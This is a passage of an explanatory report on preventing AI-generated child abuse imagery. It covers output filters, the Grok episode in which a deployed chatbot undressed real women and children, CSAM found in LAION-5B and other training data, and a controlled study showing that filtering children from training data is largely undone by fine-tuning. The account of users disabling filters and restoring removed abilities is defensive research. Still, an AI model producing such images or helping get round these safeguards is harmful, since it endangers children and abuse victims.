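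Monitoring is weakest against a person's first offence, since there is no earlier behaviour to notice. It usually acts after at least one attempt, and if other filters failed, the image may already exist. OpenAI says that some banned users open new accounts, and it has investigators who look for them. Others move to a different service. OpenAI has begun taking part in Lantern, a programme through which technology companies warn each other about offenders, but this cannot stop a person running a model on a private computer.

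### When the user controls the filter

The release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 showed how little a filter can do for an open-weight model. Stability AI let anyone download this text-to-image model and supplied a safety filter with it. The filter compared the embedding of each finished picture with the embeddings of a fixed list of sexual concepts. If the picture was too close to any of them, the user received a black image.

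The filter ran on the user's own computer, so users could switch it off without changing how the model worked. Making the filter more accurate would not have helped, because users could have switched off even a perfect one just as easily.

Filters still protect people when a company hosts an open-weight model as a service, because the company controls the computer running it. For example, fal uses OpenAI's classifier. But a user blocked by the hosted service can download the same model and run it without the filter. For open-weight models, this strongly supports the first premise of the argument for acting during training.

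### The Grok episode

Grok is a closed-weight chatbot built into the social network X, so its operator controlled every filter. In late 2025, X users found that they could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok in writing to alter it. They used it to undress women and children and put them in sexualised poses, and the results appeared publicly on X.

AI Forensics, a European research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in an hour during the same episode.

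*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 abuse images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number from a sample of Grok's output. It is better read as a rough estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children than as a minimum count of images that analysts had judged illegal. Even half that number would exceed the 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos that the IWF found in all of 2025, although the two organisations counted in very different ways.

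X patched Grok after intimate images made with it had already spread. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports that Ofcom was dissatisfied with X's first response. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images of others. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this and continued its investigation.

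Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women in June, five months after the patch. Neither finding is specifically about children, so they are better evidence of incomplete filtering in general than of continuing child abuse imagery.

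Regulators have moved much more slowly than X's engineers. In February, Ofcom (2026) set out the next steps in its investigation into X and the limits of the UK's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. In October it disclosed new restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It narrowed the case to how X handled illegal content and users' reports and complaints, because X had by then changed its age checks for pornography.

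The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also still open in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and had classed the spread of abuse material as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

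The episode is a poor test of what filters can do, because Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle concludes that its guardrails "were removed, or never built". Acting during training would not have solved the problem of an unwilling developer, since one that neglects filters is also unlikely to take care over training data. Vergnolle cites accusations that Grok's developer trained the model on abuse material.

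The episode shows that a filter protects children only while its operator chooses to run it properly. If a model can produce the images, a single product decision can give millions of people that ability, and the operator may learn of the mistake only once the images appear. The same mistake would have done less harm if the model had never learned to make them.

### What filters do well

Operators can change a filter quickly. A hotline can add a hash or a company can add a blocked word within hours, while retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Rewriting the policy that OpenAI's safety-reasoning model applies takes less time than retraining even a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new product with stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. If a filter blocks too much, the operator can easily restore the answers it wrongly withheld, whereas restoring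 knowledge that a developer left out of a model means training the model again.

Filters also produce evidence. When a filter flags an attempt to make an abuse image, a reviewer can examine it and send a report to a hotline, with details such as the internet address and the device, which may lead the police to someone who is abusing a child. If a model simply lacks the ability to make the image, the offender gets a useless picture and nobody else learns of the attempt. Runway scans everything its users upload and has staff check every flag. The company says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. OpenAI prepares a further report for priority handling when there are signs that abuse is ongoing.

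Some offences involve no failure of training. A person who uploads an existing abuse photograph has committed a crime whatever the model does next, and only a check on uploads will find the photograph, which may show a child nobody has yet identified.

Finally, filters catch harmful images that a model can still produce after developers have cleaned its training data. Developers cannot be sure they have removed every harmful image from billions, and concept composition can let a model produce content that appeared in none of its training images. An output filter checks the generated image itself, so developers don't need to know how the model became able to produce it.

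Many smaller services have gone without these benefits. ROOST says a few companies file the vast majority of reports to hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It blames expensive classifiers, poor documentation and the cost of building a system for review and reporting. Free tools could help with all of these for services that want to use them. If more companies start looking for abuse material, the number of reports may rise even if the amount of material stays the same.

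## Cleaning the training data and keeping children apart from sexual content

The first step in protecting children when training a model is to remove abuse images from the data, but until late 2023 nobody had measured how many of them a large public dataset contained.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions. A nonprofit called LAION compiled it for AI research, with funding from Stability AI, and the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it. Developers download the pictures from the links, because the dataset doesn't include them.

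In September 2023, after a tip from outside, the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the dataset for abuse material. Its chief technologist, David Thiel, could not simply look at suspicious pictures, because most American institutions may not lawfully view abuse material even to verify it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, instead combined several automatic methods with checks by outside organisations. He explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

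1. Thiel selected the links most likely to lead to abuse images, using captions and LAION's own rating of how sexual each picture was.
2. He sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each picture and compared its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may view such material, checked the matches and discarded mistakes.
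4. Thiel searched the dataset for pictures whose embeddings resembled those of the confirmed images, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
5. He ran a Thorn classifier on candidates that matched nothing, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre.
6. He compared the exact hashes recorded in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

The pictures in the original tip produced no matches, but the wider search found 3,226 suspected abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). Some came from mainstream social networks and popular adult video sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. A developer could not have kept them all out just by avoiding notorious websites.

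The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked no longer worked but may have worked when developers downloaded the pictures. Hash lists are also incomplete. Thiel told Hendrix that the total was probably at least 30% higher than his count, and his "gut feeling" was that it could be two to five times as high.

Even the higher estimates amount to only a few images per million. The study concluded that these images probably had some influence on the models, but it did not conclude that so few had drastically changed what the models could produce, beyond what combining separate concepts already allowed. It identified repeated images as a greater concern, because repetition could teach a model the likeness of a particular victim.

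### The withdrawal and the cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, as soon as it learned of the findings. It complained that it had heard about them from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. This was a fair point, since security researchers normally warn an organisation first so that it can fix a problem before the public hears of it. But LAION's own record was not good either. 404 Media reported that a user had flagged a suspicious entry in August 2022 and waited seven months for a response.

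Deleting the harmful links from the dataset could expose them, because many people already had copies and anyone could compare an old copy with the corrected one to obtain a list of links to abuse images. Thiel began the project hoping to remove the harmful entries, but by the end he thought the dataset needed a much more drastic revision, such as leaving out all explicit pictures or all pictures of children.

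LAION solved the comparison problem by deleting tens of millions of harmless links along with the matching ones. LAION (2024) released the result as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. It had checked the dataset against more than 16 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre, as well as hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that outside organisations had confirmed. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

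LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of known images, since LAION did not use perceptual hashes. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes Thiel supplied matched anything in LAION's records, and LAION does not explain why the others did not. LAION's result is therefore compatible with Thiel's belief that the real number was higher.

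The cleaned dataset did not change models already trained on the old one, which had been in circulation since March 2022. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but also asked companies to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway had released one of the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which people had been able to download for almost two years. The company took it down from Hugging Face that same week, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

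### Abuse images in other training data

Researchers could examine LAION-5B because it was public. Thiel suspects that other image generators have similar problems to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check private datasets.

Another public dataset, NudeNet, was much worse for its size. It contains more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to recognise nudity. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, reports that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed known victims. The 680 images make up roughly one in a thousand of the dataset, compared with about one in two million for the suspected images in LAION-5B. The two counts do not cover identical categories, but a collection drawn partly from pornography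 sites is clearly a riskier source than the web as a whole.

NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of these more closely and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Some software that developers might use to clean their data had therefore been trained on abuse images.

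Amazon's figures are the most detailed from any company. Its 1.1 million reports to NCMEC in 2025 came from scanning training data with a deliberately loose threshold. Amazon has since had people review the files.

| Amazon's scan of training data in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Files flagged, removed and reported | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as CSAM after review | 4,376 |
| False positives, with reports withdrawn | 1,093,671 |

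Only about one in 250 flags was correct. Amazon scanned "billions" of files, so confirmed abuse material made up at most about two in every million. That is close to the rate in LAION-5B, which suggests that data collected from the web typically contains a small amount of known abuse material.

The loose threshold made sense for cleaning the data, because losing about a million harmless files out of billions is unlikely to have made Amazon's models noticeably worse. The harm came from reporting every match before anyone had checked it. A developer can use a loose threshold to decide what to delete and still report far fewer files.

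Reports also need to include where the material came from, so that someone can have it taken down. In January 2026 an NCMEC official told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports contained almost no such information and were unusable. Amazon replied that it did not have the data, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon later gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files, so it could recover at least some of the information. NCMEC says Amazon's reports have improved significantly since early 2026.

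Other companies have disclosed much less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported possible abuse material found there. Anthropic said it searches its data but has not reported any. Meta also searches its data but did not comment on whether it had found anything. The NCMEC official said that companies other than Amazon had made "a handful of reports" from training data in 2025, but NCMEC later counted more than 12,000. These are hard to reconcile unless the official meant that the number was small compared with Amazon's million.

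Many developers of open-weight models disclose almost nothing. Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of all ten video model families in their study about safeguards. One replied, saying briefly that it had filtered sexual content, but it did not specify how. A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that more companies, including "some of the biggest players", had begun asking for help cleaning datasets over the previous year, but did not name them.

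### Why adult-content filters miss some abuse images

An ordinary adult-content filter would have caught most of the known abuse images in LAION-5B. Thiel found that the majority scored above 90% on LAION's own classifier for sexual content, and LAION saw the same pattern when it matched the dataset against hash lists.

LAION later chose a cut-off score of 0.95 for one version of its cleaned dataset. A filter with that cut-off would have missed 92 of the images Thiel detected, because they scored lower. If these 92 are among the 3,226 suspected images, the filter would have missed about 3%. The real share is probably larger, because Thiel began his search among pictures that the classifier had already rated as sexual, which made abuse images with low ratings harder for him to find.

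One likely reason for low ratings is that the classifier scores how sexual a picture looks, regardless of age. CSAM includes pictures that sexualise a child without showing a sexual act, and software trained mainly on adult pornography may not flag them. A nudity detector may also make the opposite mistake and remove harmless family photographs and medical pictures.

LAION had also tried to remove illegal material before it first released the dataset. It used a model that compares pictures with words, and gave it a list of terms to look for. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the terms made little sense. One was a legal term for someone below the age of consent, which describes a person's legal status and doesn't match any visual concept in an image model. Thiel thought LAION could have removed all the *known* abuse images by working with a child-safety organisation from the start.

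A stricter cut-off catches more but removes more lawful material. LAION released its cleaned dataset in two versions:

| Version of Re-LAION-5B | What LAION removed besides known abuse links | Pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Pictures rated above 0.95 whose text also looked suspicious | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Research-safe | Also most other sexual content, using a cut-off of 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |

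Removing most sexual content therefore shrank the dataset by only 3%, although the lost pictures may include some that are hard to replace, such as those of medical subjects.

LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough by themselves and advised other dataset builders to obtain hash lists from child-safety organisations.

### How a model combines what it learned separately

A developer who found every abuse image in the training data would still have to deal with concept composition, a model's ability to combine concepts it learned from separate images. Thiel pointed out that the first Stable Diffusion models had learned from both pictures of children and adult sexual content. This ability also makes image generators useful. Someone who asks for an astronaut riding a horse expects a picture even if the training data contained no such picture.

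Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this ability in diffusion models on an artificial task. Their 2023 paper is called *Compositional abilities emerge multiplicatively*. "Multiplicatively" means that the ability to draw a combination depends on the product of the abilities to draw its parts. If a model draws one concept correctly with probability a and another with probability b, then it draws both together with a probability of roughly

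a × b.

In a hypothetical example, a model that manages each of two concepts 10% of the time manages the combination 1% of the time. At 50% for each concept, the combination succeeds 25% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 81% of the time. Someone who tests only for the combination may therefore see almost no success for much of training, then a rapid rise.

If this relationship holds for large models, a developer can prevent the combination by making the model unable to draw just one of the two concepts. But weakening one concept slightly would do little. If a model's success rate with one concept fell from 90% to 80% and the other stayed at 90%, it would still draw the combination successfully 72% of the time.

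Kale and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn demonstrated composition in 2026. They could not lawfully test the combination that worried them, so they used hair colour and glasses as harmless stand-ins. They trained small diffusion models on portraits of celebrities, some showing blond people without glasses and the rest showing people with other hair colours wearing glasses. The models produced pictures of blond people in glasses, even though none of the training portraits showed that combination.

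The experiment clearly proves that a model can combine concepts without having seen any examples of the combination. It is weaker evidence about how easily a model combines childhood with sexual content, because glasses cover a small part of the face and look much the same on everyone, while age affects the whole body. However, commercial image generators are far larger than these models and much better at combining concepts.

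### How many examples a model needs

Developers can rarely remove every example of a concept, so it matters how many examples a model needs to learn it. Kale and colleagues kept 4,000 portraits of people with one hair colour and varied the number of portraits with glasses.

| Test | Portraits with glasses | Generated pictures showing the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, little steering | 750 | about 0.1% |
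| Blond hair, little steering | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Black hair, deliberate steering | 64 | 9% |
| Black hair, deliberate steering | 250 | 27% |

In the test with blond hair, a third more examples made the combination about fifteen times as common. Okawa and colleagues had also found this kind of sharp threshold. It offers some hope that imperfect cleaning can work, because a developer who keeps the number of examples below the threshold could prevent most unwanted combinations without removing every picture.

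The results with black hair are less encouraging. Here the researchers steered the model towards the combination, and 64 examples were enough for the model to produce it almost one time in ten. In the blond-hair test they did little to encourage the combination, so that result is relevant to an ordinary user who might see a harmful picture by accident. An offender would try to get the combination, so the black-hair test is the better guide to deliberate misuse. The tests also differ in hair colour, so it is unclear exactly how much of the difference in results comes from steering.

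The 64 overlooked pictures in the experiment made up about 1.6% of all the training pictures, so the result doesn't show that 64 would be enough to spoil a commercial dataset. Suppose a dataset of five billion pictures includes 50 million of children, and a developer finds and removes 99.9% of them. That leaves 50,000, which is hundreds of times more than 64 but only 0.001% of the dataset. Cleaning at this level will probably fail if the number of examples determines what a model learns, but it might succeed if their share of the dataset matters more.

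Kale and colleagues do not know how the threshold changes in larger models and list the effect of partial cleaning as an open problem. They want formal guarantees about what a model cannot produce, because researchers are not allowed to test models exhaustively. No image generator trained on web data has such a guarantee.

### Choosing what to leave out

To prevent the combination, a developer can leave out pictures of all people, adult sexual content or pictures of children.

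OpenAI removed pictures of people from the training data for the public version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model that Nichol and colleagues described in 2021. The public version was smaller than the full model, which OpenAI kept private. Removing people deals with sexual images of both adults and children, and the developer does not have to estimate anyone's age. But a model that cannot draw people is useless for most illustration, advertising and film, so the approach suits a research release better than a product.

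Most users lose much less when developers leave out adult sexual content. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 2, a closed-weight model released in April 2022. It also blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 successfully on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people. This record is good, but OpenAI used so many protections at once that nobody can tell how much of it was due to the training data.

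The third choice, leaving out children, would let a developer keep lawful adult content, but the model would be poor at producing family scenes, school materials and pictures for children's books. The developer would also have to recognise children in billions of pictures, including teenagers who look adult and children in the background of a crowd. A controlled experiment, described in the next section, tested how well this works.

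| Left out | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All people | The model is useless for most ordinary work | Users can teach the model about people through fine-tuning |
| Adult sexual content | Lawful adult images, and some art and medical pictures | The filter misses some pictures, and fine-tuning can restore the concept |
| Children | Ordinary pictures of families, schools and childhood | Ages are hard to judge, and a user may supply a photograph of a child |

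The last weakness matters a great deal for image editing. Someone who alters a photograph of a real child has already supplied the child's appearance, so the model only needs to add the sexual content. A model that never learned to draw children could still do this, but it would be much harder for one that never learned to draw naked bodies. Many of the identified victims of AI-generated abuse images are real children whose photographs someone altered, so removing sexual content seems the better choice for a general-purpose model that can edit pictures. This conclusion follows from how editing works, but no published experiment has compared the choices directly.

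A company that sells lawful adult imagery needs sexual content in its training data, so leaving out images of children makes more sense. A company that wants to serve both adult and general markets could train two models, one without images of children and one without sexual content. That would cost more, and the developer would still have to sort the pictures correctly.

Some researchers hope to avoid this choice. Kale and colleagues describe designs in which the model looks up sensitive material in a separate store that the developer can disconnect. Others try to identify which concepts a model is using as it makes a picture, so that the model could block a combination of concepts while still allowing each one separately. These designs could preserve much more lawful use. But a separate store works only if the developer can reliably recognise what belongs in it, and the model may become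 worse at making harmless pictures. Some concepts are also hard to separate. A medical picture of a child, for example, may show nudity for a legitimate reason.

### What happened when Stability AI removed adult content

Stable Diffusion offers the best evidence of what happens when a developer removes adult content from an open-weight model's training data. Stability AI and its partners released version 1 between August and October 2022, after training it on web data that included pornography. For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI used LAION's classifier to remove adult content from the training data. In July 2023 it released a larger model, SDXL.

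Kamachee and colleagues later searched one model-sharing site for explicit pictures and for modified copies of each model that users had tagged as explicit.

| Model | Adult content in the training data | Explicit search results | Modified models tagged explicit | Explicit models per ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Included | at least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Version 2 | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
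| SDXL | Not disclosed | at least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 1 had at least 1,400 times as many search results as version 2, and the true ratio is higher because the site stops counting at 100,000 for each search. The totals combine several searches, so they may count some pictures more than once, but that could not explain a gap this large.

Popularity could explain much of the difference. From the last two columns of the table, we can estimate that version 1 had about 76,000 *ordinary* modified models and version 2 about 930. People made about 80 times fewer ordinary models from version 2, and about 200 times fewer explicit ones. Relative to overall use, explicit models were about two-fifths as common for version 2 as for version 1. This is still a substantial reduction, but far smaller than the drop in raw counts.

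The reason version 2 was unpopular is less clear. Users complained online that it could not make explicit pictures, and one wrote that people had abandoned it for that reason. If they were right, the filtering partly caused the low popularity, and adjusting for popularity hides some of what the filtering achieved. But users also complained that version 2 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Stability AI had changed other parts of the model too, so some people would probably have preferred version 1 even if both had learned from the same pictures. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that design changes and users' preferences may have contributed.

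Version 1 was also still available and free, so users who wanted explicit images could keep using it. The low figures for version 2 are evidence that few people chose to add sexual content to a filtered model when an unfiltered one was easy to get, but they do not prove that filtering reduced the total number of explicit images people made. The result might be different for a filtered model that is clearly better than any unfiltered one, because users would have more reason to modify it.

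The 186 explicit models made from version 2 suggest that at least some users put back what Stability AI had removed. Filtering made misuse harder without preventing it, and the comparison does not measure how much harder it became for a determined person.

Despite its large numbers, SDXL is limited evidence that training data determines how people use a model. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI went back to training on adult content after the backlash against version 2. This is plausible, but the company's technical report gives no details about adult content in the data. The researchers infer the change largely from how people used SDXL, so that usage cannot also be independent proof of the claim. SDXL was also popular in general, and users may have added some of its explicit abilities themselves.

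If Stability AI did reverse its decision, the episode shows the risk of relying on developers to protect children voluntarily. The company lost users when it removed adult content, and those users could return to its earlier model or switch to a competitor's. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to weaken its filtering, and outsiders may not notice because few developers publish what they removed.

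Like the researchers' video counts, the comparison covers adult content, not abuse images. Version 2 would have had more trouble producing the sexual part of an abuse image, so it is reasonable to expect some protection for children, but how much is unknown. Filtering does not always have a visible effect on adult content. For the popular video model whose developer had reported filtering its data, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter was too weak, users restored the missing ability, or the model combined things the filter had left in.

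## An experiment on removing children from training images

In 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human advised developers to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), released more than a year later, was the first published controlled test of whether removing the children would work. The researchers trained text-to-image models with and without most of the pictures of children, then measured how much harder it was to get a picture of a child from the filtered models. Creţu presented the work in 2026 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

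Concept filtering means removing every training example that shows a chosen concept. The researchers chose to filter out children because "person under 18" is a clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and so hard to detect. They counted drawings, statues and pictures of only part of a child's body as images of children. If a developer removed only photographs of children, the model could still learn a child's proportions from a statue and draw them in a photographic style.

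### Security as a game

Cryptographers often define security as a game between an attacker and a defender. A system is secure if the attacker almost never wins. Creţu and colleagues define a similar game for image generators. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker may change the developer's model M through further training, which gives a new model M′. Someone who only types prompts leaves the model alone, so M′ = M.
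2. The attacker chooses a prompt p and some random starting noise z.
3. The model produces a picture, x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L describes the picture. The attacker wins if L(x) matches what they wanted.

Besides whether the picture is abuse material, L can record how old the child looks, whether the picture resembles a photograph, and whether it resembles one particular child. These details matter because an attacker who wants a realistic picture of a young child has not succeeded if the model produces a cartoon of a teenager.

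A model would be perfectly secure if no combination of prompt, noise and further training ever won. Nobody can prove this about current models, and there are far too many combinations to test. The researchers therefore measure how many attempts an attacker needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

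1 − (1 − r)^n.

The difficulty Q is the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability r = 0.25, ten attempts give a 94.4% chance and eleven give 95.8%, so Q = 11.

| Success rate of one attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 78% | 2 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When r is small, Q is roughly 3/r. Even the last row is not very reassuring, since a computer can make thousands of pictures unattended.

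The attacker's total time is the time needed to change the model plus Q times the time needed to make and check one picture. A developer could require this total to exceed some long period, such as the researchers' example of 20 years. For a closed-weight model, that means making Q very large. For an open-weight model, changing the model should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. This demanding standard partly explains why the researchers' conclusions are so severe.

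### Finding the children

A developer who wants to filter out images of children has to find them first. Most age-estimation software detects a face and estimates its age, and researchers usually test it on photographs of clearly visible faces. Training data also includes images of children seen from behind or in the background of a crowd, as well as cartoons.

Kireev, Meier and colleagues built a benchmark that includes such pictures, described in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025). They started from CC3M, a Google dataset of web pictures with cleaned-up captions, and could still download 2,267,817 of the pictures. Software selected the 41.9% that showed people, and two researchers labelled a random 10,000 of these by hand, judging by apparent age. They marked a picture as showing a child if they thought this more likely than not. They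 could not agree on 63 pictures. Of the rest, 1,675 (16.9%) showed a child.

Existing tools did poorly on this benchmark. A language model that read only the captions found 45.9% of the pictures of children, and a commercial face-based age estimator found 64.1%. Counting every picture that either tool flagged raised the share to 75.3%. Face detection fails when a child has turned away from the camera, and captions often don't mention the children in a picture, such as one that described only a whale washed up on a beach.

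Creţu and colleagues then tested more than 20 methods on the same pictures. The table gives the most sensitive method of each kind.

| What the detector used | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The last method combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a long list of words for children. It flagged a picture if either part suggested a child. The word list caused many of the false alarms because it also matched letters inside longer words in captions, such as "brat" in "celebration".

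The researchers used this method to filter CC3M, and their estimate of what it missed follows from the figures above:

- 2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 ≈ 160,600 pictures of children in the dataset
- 160,600 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 9,800 pictures of children left after filtering

They treat this as a minimum. The filter also removed 27.2% of the dataset, although only about 7% of the pictures showed a child, so roughly three out of four pictures it removed contained no children.

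The second training set, LAION-Face, has 34.3 million web pictures in which software detected a face. The same filter caught 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000 in the set. Another method caught 92.4% of them in a labelled sample, but it relied on online services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, or almost 33 years, to process the whole set.

Caetano and colleagues had reported a higher detection rate of 99% in 2025, but their task was easier because they tested only pictures whose captions contained words related to children and did not count drawings or other fictional children. A filter that detects 93.9% of pictures of children would still leave more than eight million of them in a dataset of two billion pictures with the same share of children as CC3M.

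### Matched models and a harmless stand-in

For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on all the pictures and another on the filtered pictures. They used the design of the first version of Stable Diffusion and kept everything else the same, including the starting weights, the order of the pictures and the random noise. As a result, the two models often produced almost the same picture from the same prompt, with the same pose and clothes, but the person looked older in the picture from the model trained on filtered pictures. The filtering therefore probably caused the main differences.

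The researchers trained only the part of the model that turns noise into pictures. To interpret prompts, they used an existing component that others had trained on unfiltered data, so it already associated the word "child" with related words and images. Developers commonly reuse this component, which makes the experiment realistic, but it also means filtering did not remove every trace of the concept.

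The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a lawful proxy for an abuse image, with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

To decide who had won each round, the researchers recruited 1,135 adults online. Each person rated 12 pictures, and about five people rated each picture. Raters used a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 to show how confident they were that the picture showed a child wearing glasses, and they estimated the child's age. A rating of 1 or more, meaning at least slightly confident, counted as a success. The value of r is the average of these yes-or-no judgements, so a success rate of 25% means that a quarter of the judgements were successes, not that everyone agreed on a quarter of the pictures. An attacker with stricter standards would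 need more attempts.

### What filtering changed

Filtering made the target harder to produce, but only slightly in absolute terms. An attacker using ordinary prompts needed 12 attempts on the filtered CC3M model and 9 on the filtered LAION-Face model to have a 95% chance of producing it.

| Model and attacker | Attempts (CC3M) | Attempts (LAION-Face) | Average apparent age (CC3M) | Average apparent age (LAION-Face) |
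|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, ordinary prompts | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, more persistent prompting | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further | baseline + 1 | baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from the German research centre where Creţu works, puts the increase at up to 10 attempts. This suggests that the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two attempts. If so, removing about 94% of the pictures of children cut the success rate of a single attempt by only about three-quarters, from at least 78% to between 22% and 24%.

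Filtering changed apparent age more than one would expect from the attempt counts. After adjusting for image style and quality, the researchers found that children generated by the filtered models looked 7.9 years older with CC3M and 7.3 years older with LAION-Face. The average apparent age was about 15, so many of them probably looked close to adulthood. A likely reason is that detectors miss teenagers more often than toddlers, which would leave mostly older children in the data, but the researchers did not test this.

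In the counts of 12 and 9, any apparent age under 18 counts as a success. This makes sense legally, because a sexual picture of a 15-year-old is abuse material. But someone who wanted pictures of a young child would have needed more attempts, so the counts understate how well the filter protected younger children, at least from people who could only type prompts.

Further training removed most of this protection. When the researchers trained the filtered models on more pictures of children, the number of attempts returned almost exactly to the baseline, though the children in the generated images still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. The added pictures were ordinary. The researchers did not need examples of the target combination because the models had already learned to depict glasses.

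Filtering made no measurable difference when the attacker adapted a model to a particular child. The researchers tested this with a few young actors who had become famous after the training data was collected, so the models could not have been trained on their faces. Raters saw no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models in how clearly the pictures showed a child in glasses or how closely they resembled the actor. The evidence here is weaker because only five people, all from the team, rated the pictures. The researchers thought it wrong to show outsiders pictures of identifiable children without the children's consent. But the result is what one would expect, since the attacker's pictures of the child give the model the information that filtering removed.

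### When the filter misses nothing

Creţu and colleagues tested whether a better detector would solve the problem of further training. They needed a concept that was certainly absent from the data, so they chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in 2022, after the datasets were compiled. The character's absence simulates a filter that has caught every example.

Prompting alone never produced the character, even with detailed descriptions. After further training on pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. The character's name contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", which might have given the model a hint, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters of the name shuffled into nonsense. This required more extensive training, but the model still succeeded in 85 of 100 pictures.

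The experiment supports using perfect filtering against someone who can only type prompts, but it also shows that such filtering cannot stop someone who can change the model's weights. The model had seen plenty of cats and cartoons, which probably made the new character easier to learn. But a model trained without images of children would have a similar advantage from having seen millions of adults. One team member judged these pictures, though it is easier to tell whether a picture shows a green cartoon cat in glasses than to judge a person's age.

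This result weakens the second premise of the argument for acting during training, that teaching a model an ability it never learned takes more work than removing a filter. It did take more work, because an attacker has to collect pictures and train the model instead of deleting a program, but the extra work was very small compared with training a model from scratch. The next section covers methods meant to make adding the ability harder.

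### Side effects on mothers, women and playgrounds

Pictures of children also contain parents, toys and classrooms, so removing these pictures takes away examples of those things too. A standard measure of image quality, which compares a model's pictures with real ones across thousands of prompts, mostly did not reflect this loss. Filtering changed the score significantly in only two of eight comparisons.

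The researchers then looked at three concepts that often appear alongside children. They gave each model a one-word prompt 50 times and asked people to rate the pictures.

| Prompt | Filtered model trained on CC3M | Filtered model trained on LAION-Face |
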